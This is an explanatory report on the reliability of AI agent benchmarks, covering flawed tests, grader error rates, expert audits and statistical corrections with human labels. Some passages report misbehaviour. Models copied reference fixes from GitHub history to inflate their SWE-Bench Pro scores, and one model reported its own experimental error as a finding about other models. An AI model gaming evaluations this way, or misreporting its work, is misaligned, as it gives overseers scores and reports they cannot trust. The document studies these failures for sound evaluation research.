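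The repairs also show how much a flag-based audit can miss. Before release, Dan and colleagues reviewed the whole set, including tasks that neither audit had flagged. Of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements, 94 came from this last review and 25 from confirmed flags. Their counts imply that at least 77 of the 94 were in unflagged tasks. Most were small additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, and some agents may have guessed these. OpenAI used a different filter, so its 445 unflagged tasks may contain fewer unstated requirements.

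On the repaired test, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. Given these high scores, few impossible tasks probably remain, but the agents may not have worked out every answer. The original fixes were public before these models existed, so the models may have learned some of them in training, and blocking internet access during a test can't remove that knowledge.

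### How a model scored 80.3% on a partly broken test

One model scored 80.3% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, passing 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

This is partly because a broken task can be easy. When tests check too little, an incomplete solution passes, and the engineers considered this the main fault in about 69 tasks. Dan and colleagues found one task whose tests covered only a new feature's error messages, so code that did nothing useful could pass.

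Agents can also guess what an overly strict test expects. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best agents solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others. An agent that solved every sound task in SWE-Bench Pro and 31% of the broken ones would score about 79%, which is not quite enough here.

Some models copied the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because models were taking solutions from the projects' stored history. In one of the trials by Dan and colleagues, a leading model copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would add almost 16 percentage points to a score on a test of 731 tasks.

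With internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites less often, in 5% of its runs. Memorization may also have contributed, though OpenAI had found much less of it in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI doesn't say how much each cause contributed to the 80.3%.

Overly strict tests lower a SWE-bench score, while weak tests and copied or memorized solutions raise it. These errors may partly cancel out for one model and not for another, so the ranking of models can be wrong even when the overall scores are believable. A project's maintainers might also reject code that passes sound tests.

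### Running code to check a flag

Patches that agents have already written can be used to check a model's judgment that a test is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix. Aggarwal and Hu then used the loosened tests to regrade 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed.

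Some of these patches may have passed only because the tests were weaker. For comparison, the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches passed. They read patches from the five tasks that produced most of these passes. In four of the tasks, the patches solved the reported problem but missed a closely related case, so the stricter tests had correctly rejected them. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were correct. At that limit, each of the 30 best agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change places in the ranking.

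The two judges had done well on tasks with known answers. They flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviewers had found too strict, and 4% of those that seemed fine. But these were clear cases: none of the three developers had objected in 2024 to the tasks that seemed fine, and nearly all of the best agents had solved them.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a higher standard for its review of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. Models from two families may report a test as too strict only after writing a different fix and showing that the test rejects it. The models upheld this complaint for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and both families agreed on 963 of those. Running the code proves that the test rejects the other fix, but it still takes judgement to decide whether that fix is correct. On 171 tasks, the models withdrew the complaint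 after reviewing and debating each other's fixes.

### BenchGuard and its false alarms

BenchGuard is a more general tool for finding faults in agent tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software set-up, and asks the model where these conflict. The person who wrote a task can find such faults hard to see because they already know what they meant.

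The researchers first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one in the reference solution. In another, the instructions asked for drugs as chemical formulas in a text notation, while the grading script looked for the drugs' names. Nobody knows how many faults BenchGuard missed, since the 12 came from its own audit.

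A better measure comes from BIXBench, a test of biological data analysis. Independent experts had revised 17 of its 50 tasks, correcting 24 faults. Five models audited the same 50 tasks and between them identified 20 of the 24 faults exactly (83.3%). The best single model found 13. A model judged which findings matched the known faults, and two other models given the same job counted 19 and 17 matches instead of 20.

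The audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes, but people then had to deal with 383 findings. Of these, 111 at least partly matched one of the experts' corrections, and Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272.

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about grading, with no sign that it affects scores | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the agent already gets | 44 |
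| Useful clarification that doesn't affect scores | 44 |
| Probable error that changes the answer | 24 |

About two thirds of the findings were no help in correcting scores. The total number of findings includes repeats, because several models often reported the same thing. For example, the 24 probable errors come from five different problems. In one of them, the reference solution leaves out two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not. Sorting the findings for the 50 tasks took less than an hour.

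At the same price per task, auditing all 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $210. Tu and colleagues haven't tested BenchGuard on this kind of task, though, and large software projects could cost more to read.

A team can reduce false alarms by acting only when several models agree, but it will also miss more faults. When Tu and colleagues required three of the five models to identify a fault exactly, the number found fell from 20 to 11. Requiring agreement led to a much smaller loss for Aggarwal and Hu. One of their two judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, caught 94% of the overly strict tests alone but also flagged 18% of the acceptable ones. Requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree lowered these figures to 89% and 4%, although Claude achieved the same rates alone. If an engineer will read every finding, the team can reasonably collect findings from several models and accept the false alarms. If the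 software will delete tasks without human review, each false alarm removes a good task, so the team should first test each model on tasks that people have already checked.

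## Experts checking the verdicts of automatic graders

The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench were mostly looking for faulty tasks. Another way to check a test is to take finished runs, have experts decide whether each one succeeded, and compare their verdicts with the official ones. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation*, did this for four tests of agents that call tools. (Koren and colleagues' paper has the same main title but is a different work.)

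The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) uses a program to grade whether a model calls the right functions with the right values. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, software checks both the database and what the agent told the customer. Model judges grade LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, which give agents large collections of tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software.

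Three experts read the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the records and the final reply, then resolved their disagreements. They spent 89 hours on 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each averaged less than four minutes.

| Test | Runs | Disagreements with the official verdict | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
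| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| BFCL | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |
| All four | 496 | 92 | 18.5% | 15–22% |

The two tests with model judges have the highest rate and the second lowest, so neither programs nor judges were clearly more reliable. Each test evaluated only one agent, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. Another agent would make different mistakes, which the same grader might judge more or less accurately. The paper doesn't report how often the three experts agreed before they settled their differences, so some of the 92 disagreements may have been close calls.

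Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, where 8 of the 11 were false fails and 3 were false passes. The two kinds partly cancel out, so the official score was five runs, or 4.5 percentage points, lower than the experts' score. The 29 errors on LiveMCPBench could have moved its score by 1 to 31 points, depending on the mix of false fails and false passes.

### A correct total that failed

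In one of the false fails, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. (The paper lists this task under retail, although it is about flights.) Two other reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. It makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the expected state. But the grader fails the run because the final reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer is cancelling.

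Repeating the task would not expose this fault, because the program makes the same mistake every time. An agent could also pass by wrongly ignoring the cancellations when adding up the costs.

One of the false passes is harder to judge. A customer asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human colleague without using the return tool. The run passes because the database stays unchanged, as it does in the reference answer. The experts thought the agent should have processed the returns. They may have disagreed with the task's author about the right outcome, rather than found that the program was wrong about what the agent had done.

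BFCL's grading errors come largely from comparing too much. On 50 multi-turn tasks, 25 runs officially failed, 20 of them because the simulated system's final state differed from the expected one. In some of these, the agent had skipped a required action. In others, the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request, or the grader had stopped before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 were real failures.

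### The same test 23 times

A model judge's verdict can also change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on all of LiveMCPBench 23 times. Its score ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), averaging 69.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Part of this variation comes from the grading. For each task, a model lists the key points that a good run should cover, and a judge grades the run against that list. The model writes a new list every time, so the same run may face stricter criteria when it is graded again. People also wrote steps for each task, but the software uses them only if the model fails to produce a list. The default judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also weaker than the one the benchmark's creators recommend.

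However, the agent redid the tasks each time, so the 18.9-point spread can't be attributed to the judge alone. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to grade one saved set of trajectories repeatedly to separate the judge's variation from the agent's.

Ordinary luck could account for much of the variation. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success and the results were independent, the standard deviation would be

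√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047,

or 4.7 points. That is the most that independent luck on each task could produce at this average, because tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add no variation. A real test has some of both. The observed 5.4 points may therefore include something that affected whole runs at once, such as an unavailable tool, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

The standard deviation is more useful than the spread, which tends to grow as a team adds runs. The difference between two single runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2 = 7.6 points, so two agents tested once each would have to score about 15 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. To detect a gap of 5 points with the same confidence, a team would need to average about nine runs of each agent.

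### Programs for facts, a judge for the rest

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose that programs should check every fact that can be read from the records, such as whether a file exists or a booking has changed. A model judge would then assess only what a program can't, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly. The judge could overturn a pass on the factual checks but not a fail. This should keep an agent from getting credit for a fluent reply about a refund it never made.

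They built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on this principle and tested six models on its 70 tasks. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), compared with 81.5% across the other four tests. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark gave a fail and the experts gave a pass.

The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.83, still a good result. The grader passed none of the 55 runs that the experts failed, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-pass rate of 5%.

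The researchers are promoting their own benchmark, and they compare it with tests that had different tasks and agents. They say the comparison isn't controlled. The experts judged that five of the six models succeeded on more than 90% of the tasks, so Tool-Veritas may be easier to grade partly because its tasks are easy. A fairer trial would apply the new grading method to the 496 runs from the audit.

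The proposal also wouldn't have saved the $708 answer. A program was already checking that fact, and it had the wrong number.

### What grading errors do to a score

The effect of such errors on a score depends on three quantities. Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the false-fail rate (the share of good runs that the grader fails) and b the false-pass rate (the share of bad runs that it passes). The good runs that pass and the bad runs that pass together make up the measured score:

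measured success = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose an automatic grader rejects 10% of true successes (a = 0.10) and accepts 15% of true failures (b = 0.15). An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time would then have a measured success rate of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 75%. For an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time, the measured rate would be 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 60%.

The grader is wrong on about 12% of the weaker agent's runs, but the agent's score is exactly right because the false passes and false fails cancel out. This happens when the true success rate p equals b / (a + b), where a is the share of successful runs graded as fails and b is the share of failed runs graded as passes. Here that value is 0.6. Agents with a higher true success rate get scores that are too low, and agents with a lower one get scores that are too high. A perfect agent would score 90%, and an agent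 that always failed would score 15%.

The gap between the two agents has shrunk from 20 points to 15 because the grader's errors multiply every gap by 1 − a − b. Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance, so in this example a team would need about 1.9 times as many tasks to establish which agent is better. But if a and b are the same for all agents and add up to less than 1, the errors can't reverse the true order. A team that only wants to choose between two versions of its agent can therefore use a fairly inaccurate grader, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for both versions.

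### When the ranking reverses

An automatic grader may not treat all agents equally, because agents phrase things differently and fail in different ways. Suppose that in the online shop, Agent A actually handles 70% of refund cases correctly and Agent B handles 65%. Agent A often writes "5–7 working days", but the shop's grading program accepts only "five to seven business days", so it marks some of Agent A's correct answers wrong.

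| Agent | True success | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 12% | 5% | 63.1% |
| B | 65% | 4% | 5% | 64.2% |

Grading errors change each agent's score by (1 − p)b − pa, which is −6.9 points for Agent A and −0.9 for Agent B. This 6-point difference in Agent B's favour is larger than the true gap of 5, so the ranking reverses. Two strong agents are often only a few points apart, so slightly unequal grading can put them in the wrong order.

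The results from Tool-Veritas suggest that real graders do treat agents differently. The table shows how many of the 70 tasks each model completed.

| Model | According to the experts | According to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66 | 62 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 62 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 37 |

By the experts' count, the first five models each completed 64 to 66 tasks. The benchmark's counts for the same models differed by up to eight tasks, mainly because it failed six GPT-4o-mini runs that the experts judged successful and no such runs by Sonnet. Some of this could be chance, since there were only 19 errors altogether. But the benchmark scored Sonnet 11 points above GPT-4o-mini, while the experts put the difference at 3.

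False-pass rates can vary even more. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that an agent that did nothing passed 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%), more than GPT-4o had passed in Yao and colleagues' own tests. In many airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that never replies also produces.

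This agent helps nobody, so its true success rate is zero and all its passes are false, which makes b 0.38 in the formula. An agent that fails by cancelling the wrong flight would have a much lower b on the same tasks, because the database check catches that mistake. The test therefore favours agents that fail by doing too little. A team can look for this weakness by running a do-nothing agent on its own tasks before testing a real one. Any task the do-nothing agent passes needs another check, such as whether the customer received an explanation.

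### Faults that hid real ability

Errors in the other direction can make a capable agent look incapable. In ELT-Bench, agents must build data pipelines that extract data from sources such as databases and files, load it into a central store, and transform it into tables that an analyst can use. In one of the benchmark's original trials, the agent software SWE-Agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, succeeded at the transformation step only 1% of the time.

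In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept everything else the same. The agent now extracted and loaded the data in 96 of 100 tasks, but it still got only 46 of the 203 final tables right (22.7%). The researchers suspected that the benchmark was flawed, because agents were doing far better on similar database work.

Researchers examined 660 mismatched columns from 81 tasks in which the agent's tables didn't match the reference. For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to write a database query that reproduced the reference values exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns and used those queries to work out where the agent's version differed. For the other 30, no reasonable reading of the task led to the reference values. A data engineer then read the model's analysis of every column and decided whether the agent or the benchmark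 was at fault.

To test these decisions, three annotators independently classified 50 of the columns. They agreed on who was at fault 94.7% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.85. When they chose among 14 detailed categories, agreement fell to 79.3% and kappa to 0.76. But all three worked from the model's analysis, so some of their agreement may come from having read the same explanation, as with the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

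The benchmark was at least partly at fault in 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%), but it caused only 33% of the mismatched columns. Most of the failed tasks also contained mistakes by the agent.

Zanoli and colleagues then made the grading program accept different ways of writing the same value, such as percentages in another format, and removed the 30 columns with unreliable answers. They kept the ambiguous task descriptions because they thought agents should be able to cope with ambiguity. The same agent's score rose from 46 tables to 66 (32.5%), and the other 137 tables still failed. If the corrected verdicts are right, the original grader had failed 20 of 66 good tables, a false-fail rate of 30%.

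The audit covered only failures, so it could not have found any false passes among the 46 passing tables. Accepting more formats and deleting columns is also very unlikely to lower a score. The true figure could be somewhat below 32.5% if some of the passing tables were wrong.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

An automatic verdict can also be correct and still leave out something the user needs. *Research Update*, published in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed on 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none ready for the project to adopt.

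Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests, so the evidence about code that passes comes from only four submissions. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. Even if half of all passing submissions were ready to use, a sample of four would include no ready ones about 6% of the time. METR estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task in these projects, so the agent's work still had some value.

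A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. This time the reviewers were four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would accept each of 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the official tests.

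The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, and METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Two maintainers might well disagree about the same patch, and a project's standards can change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

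After the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. The models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, so the unadjusted gap implies that the maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts, or a little over a third of those that passed.

The adjustment is uncertain because 47 patches are a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 17 and 30 points, still a large difference. METR also found that the maintainers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that result largely disappears if the comparison includes only the best model at each point in time.

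Many of the rejected patches solved the reported problem. The maintainers turned some down because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't work. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

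METR's main figures assume that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one task. OpenAI's engineers had found unfair tests in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because with one case in 27 the true rate could be as high as 19%.

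### Two models that tie on benchmarks

Hand grading can also separate models that look equal on automatic tests. The research group Epoch AI tried this on tasks from its own work. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, without human help.

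The score is the share of requirements the work met, using the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a score of 65% still means the task failed, because someone would have to find and fix the remaining faults. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the report existed and contained results would have missed this error.

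*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. The table compares the hand-graded scores with Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Index | Hand-graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
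| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about equally good on the index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own work. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, Anthropic's model had improved a great deal at this work within weeks, while OpenAI's had not improved.

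The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, a few unusual results could move the average a lot. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The tasks also come from a single employer, and the other model might do better at another workplace.

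None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. A pass/fail grader would have given all of them 0%. Fable and Astra scored differently only because people awarded partial credit.

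## Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Grading by hand, as Epoch did, is too slow for thousands of runs. A team can have a model judge grade every run and people grade a small random sample. The team then uses the sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is and corrects for it. Survey statisticians have long made corrections like this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended them to predictions from any machine-learning system.

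### From 72% to 64%

Suppose the online shop's refund agent has completed 10,000 simulated conversations, and a model judge passes 72% of them. Support staff grade a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 118 | 10 |
| Person: fail | 26 | 46 |

With N runs in total, n of them labelled by people, and a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0, the corrected success rate is

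(judge's average over all N runs) + (average of human verdict − judge verdict over the n labelled runs).

Each of the 26 false passes contributes −1 to the second average, each of the 10 false fails contributes +1, and agreements contribute 0. The average difference is (10 − 26) / 200, or −8 points, so the corrected rate is 64%.

Chance affects both averages, so the variance of the corrected rate has two parts:

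(variance of the differences) / n + (variance of the judge's verdicts) / N.

The differences have a variance of 36/200 − 0.08² = 0.1736, and the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The standard error is therefore

√(0.1736/200 + 0.2016/10,000) = 0.030,

or 3.0 points. The 200 human labels alone would also give 64%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. It would take about 260 human labels to reach 3.0 points without the judge, so its 10,000 verdicts are worth about 60 extra labels.

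The uncorrected 72% has a standard error of only 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval of 71.1% to 72.9%. The corrected interval is wider and lies entirely below that, from about 58% to 70%. Having the judge grade a million runs would further narrow the interval around the wrong figure, but would barely reduce the standard error of the corrected one, from 2.98 points to 2.95.

A tuned version of the method gets more out of the same labels by giving the judge less weight:

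(human pass rate in the sample) + λ × (judge's pass rate over all runs − judge's pass rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value is the covariance between the human and judge verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here that is 0.129 / (1.02 × 0.2016) = 0.63. The estimate is still 64%, but the standard error falls to 2.7 points, which is the precision that about 310 human labels would give on their own, rather than 200. When λ is 1, a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, but tuning λ prevents this if there are enough labels to estimate it well.

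### ARES, an early application

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to question-answering systems that retrieve a passage from a collection of documents and write an answer from it. It checks whether the passage is relevant to the question, and whether the answer is faithful to the passage and addresses the question.

A language model first writes questions and answers from the documents, guided by a few examples. The software keeps a question only if a search for it returns the passage it came from. It then creates bad examples by pairing questions with the wrong passages or answers. The harder ones use another passage from the same document, or an answer that the model wrote to contradict the passage. Three small judge models, one for each quality, learn from this synthetic data, and the human labels are used to correct their scores.

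To test ARES, the researchers built nine mock systems for each of six datasets by mixing right and wrong passages and answers in known proportions, so that true success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. They measured how well each method's ranking of the systems matched the true ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. ARES averaged 0.92 with 300 human labels. Ranking the systems from labels alone, without a judge, averaged 0.83 with 150 labelled outputs from each mock system, or 1,350 in total.

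Most of this advantage came from the judges, which averaged 0.88 before any correction. It is unclear how the correction raised this to 0.92, because the researchers used the same 300 labels to correct all nine systems. With the plain formula, that would move every score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. The researchers also used the human-labelled set to decide when to stop training the judges, although Angelopoulos and colleagues' method assumes that the judge is independent of the labels that correct it. The judges may therefore have made slightly fewer mistakes on those labels than elsewhere.

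The correction more clearly improved the scores themselves. On one set of real answers, the judge for faithfulness was right only 62.5% of the time, but the corrected share of faithful answers was 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that good results required at least about 150 labels. Judges trained on English questions did badly in other languages and on code, where tau fell to about 0.3.

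### Correcting verdicts on agents

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present GLIDE, a free software library for these corrections. They tried it on R-Judge, a safety test of 568 recorded conversations between users and AI systems. Experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while a model judge flagged 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the risk rate from those 100 and the judge's verdicts. They repeated this 1,000 times, keeping a different set of expert labels each time.

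The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and they were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the 100 human labels alone. Without the judge, intervals that narrow would have required between 143 and 157 human labels. Intervals based only on the judge were narrower still, but they were centred on the wrong rate.

Comparing several agents is harder, because a team may be tempted to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a correction that runs the earlier formula for measured success in reverse, with a again the false-fail rate and b the false-pass rate:

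true success = (measured success − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the shop's sample, a is 10/128, or 7.8%, and b is 26/72, or 36.1%. The formula turns the judge's 72% into 64%, the same as before. Suppose a second agent also succeeds 64% of the time but has longer conversations, and the judge wrongly fails 30% of its good runs. The judge passes 58% of this agent's runs. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives 39%, which is much further from the true 64%.

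Judges of real agents may vary this much. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that graded web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, which doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

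In the paper's own simulation of four agents, reusing one set of error rates produced average errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 trials. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's own runs, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. The simulation was only partly based on real data, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain. But the remedy relies on random sampling, so it would work even if the judge's errors followed a different pattern.

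Adding more judges is a poor substitute for human labels. In theory, you can work out the true success rate from how often three judges agree, if their mistakes are independent. But real judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same model. As Ameur and colleagues made the simulated judges' mistakes more alike, the average error of this method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With human labels on a random 10% of runs, the average error stayed at or below 1 point.

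### The limit on saved labels

Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the saving in human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that each label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the shop's case, ρ is 0.60, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than about 312.

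They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning that it agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of each human label. The proof also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, that verdicts are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is right on average. Comparing agreement with success makes most sense for tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do.

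To see where the limit comes from, suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs and a judge is also right about 900 of them. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are failures to find. In the best case, it catches all 100 failures, and its mistakes are all good runs that it fails. The 800 runs it passes are then all good, and half of the 200 it fails are good. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so each human label is worth at most 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without the judge. If the mistakes are instead 50 false passes and 50 false fails, each label is worth only about 1.25.

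The shop's judge agrees with people on 82% of runs, well above the agent's success rate of 64%, so the theorem does not apply to it. Even so, using the judge does not double the effective number of human labels. A high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving. As in the kappa example, two graders who each pass a random 90% of runs also agree on 82% of them, and a judge that passes runs at random saves no human labels.

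Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's confidence instead raised the saving, which then slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3-70B as well. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

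A judge can exceed the limit of two if judging is much easier than the task. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to ten. In the 1,000 runs above, such a judge would make 20 mistakes, and each label could be worth up to 5.4. A program that compares databases might be this accurate if its reference answers are right, but audits show that they often aren't. To keep this advantage, a judge also has to improve along with the agents. A judge that is wrong on 2% of runs makes a fifth as many mistakes as an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but twice as many as an agent that succeeds 99% of the time.

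### Correct verdicts on the wrong tasks

The shop's 64% estimates success on the generated conversations. If these are easier than real requests, the figure will be too high for real customers, even if people label all 10,000 conversations.

Researchers who use language models to answer surveys face the same problem. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 45% of people would answer yes to a question, but a model answers yes 50% of the time. A standard 95% interval based on 100 generated answers contains the true 45% in about 81% of attempts. With 1,000 generated answers, it does so in only 11%, because the interval narrows around the model's 50%.

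Real people's answers can correct the model's if everyone in the population has some chance of being sampled and researchers know each person's chance. With volunteers, researchers have to assume that similar people who didn't take part would answer the same way, and the volunteers must include every relevant kind of person. The gain in precision can also be small. In one comparison that Hou and Wang review, using a survey about diet, tuning the weight given to the model's answers improved precision about as much as collecting 14% more human answers would have. Giving the model full weight made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone.

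A correction also applies only to the statistic it was made for. Suppose that two groups of equal size would answer yes 30% and 70% of the time, while the model answers yes 50% of the time for both. The overall average is right and needs no correction, but the 40-point difference between the groups is lost. Similarly, correcting the refund agent's overall score doesn't show whether it serves customers with gift cards worse than other customers. Finding that out requires enough human labels on gift-card cases.

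The shop can partly adjust for a difference in mix between generated and real requests. Suppose half the generated requests are simple returns, with a corrected success rate of 80%, and half are disputed charges, with a corrected rate of 48%. If only a quarter of real requests are simple returns and the rest are disputes, the expected success rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 48% = 56%. But this assumes that generated disputes are as hard as real ones. If the agent settles only 40% of real disputes, its true success rate is 50%. The shop needs the outcomes of real requests to find this out. Once it has them, a judge can grade them all and people can label a random sample.

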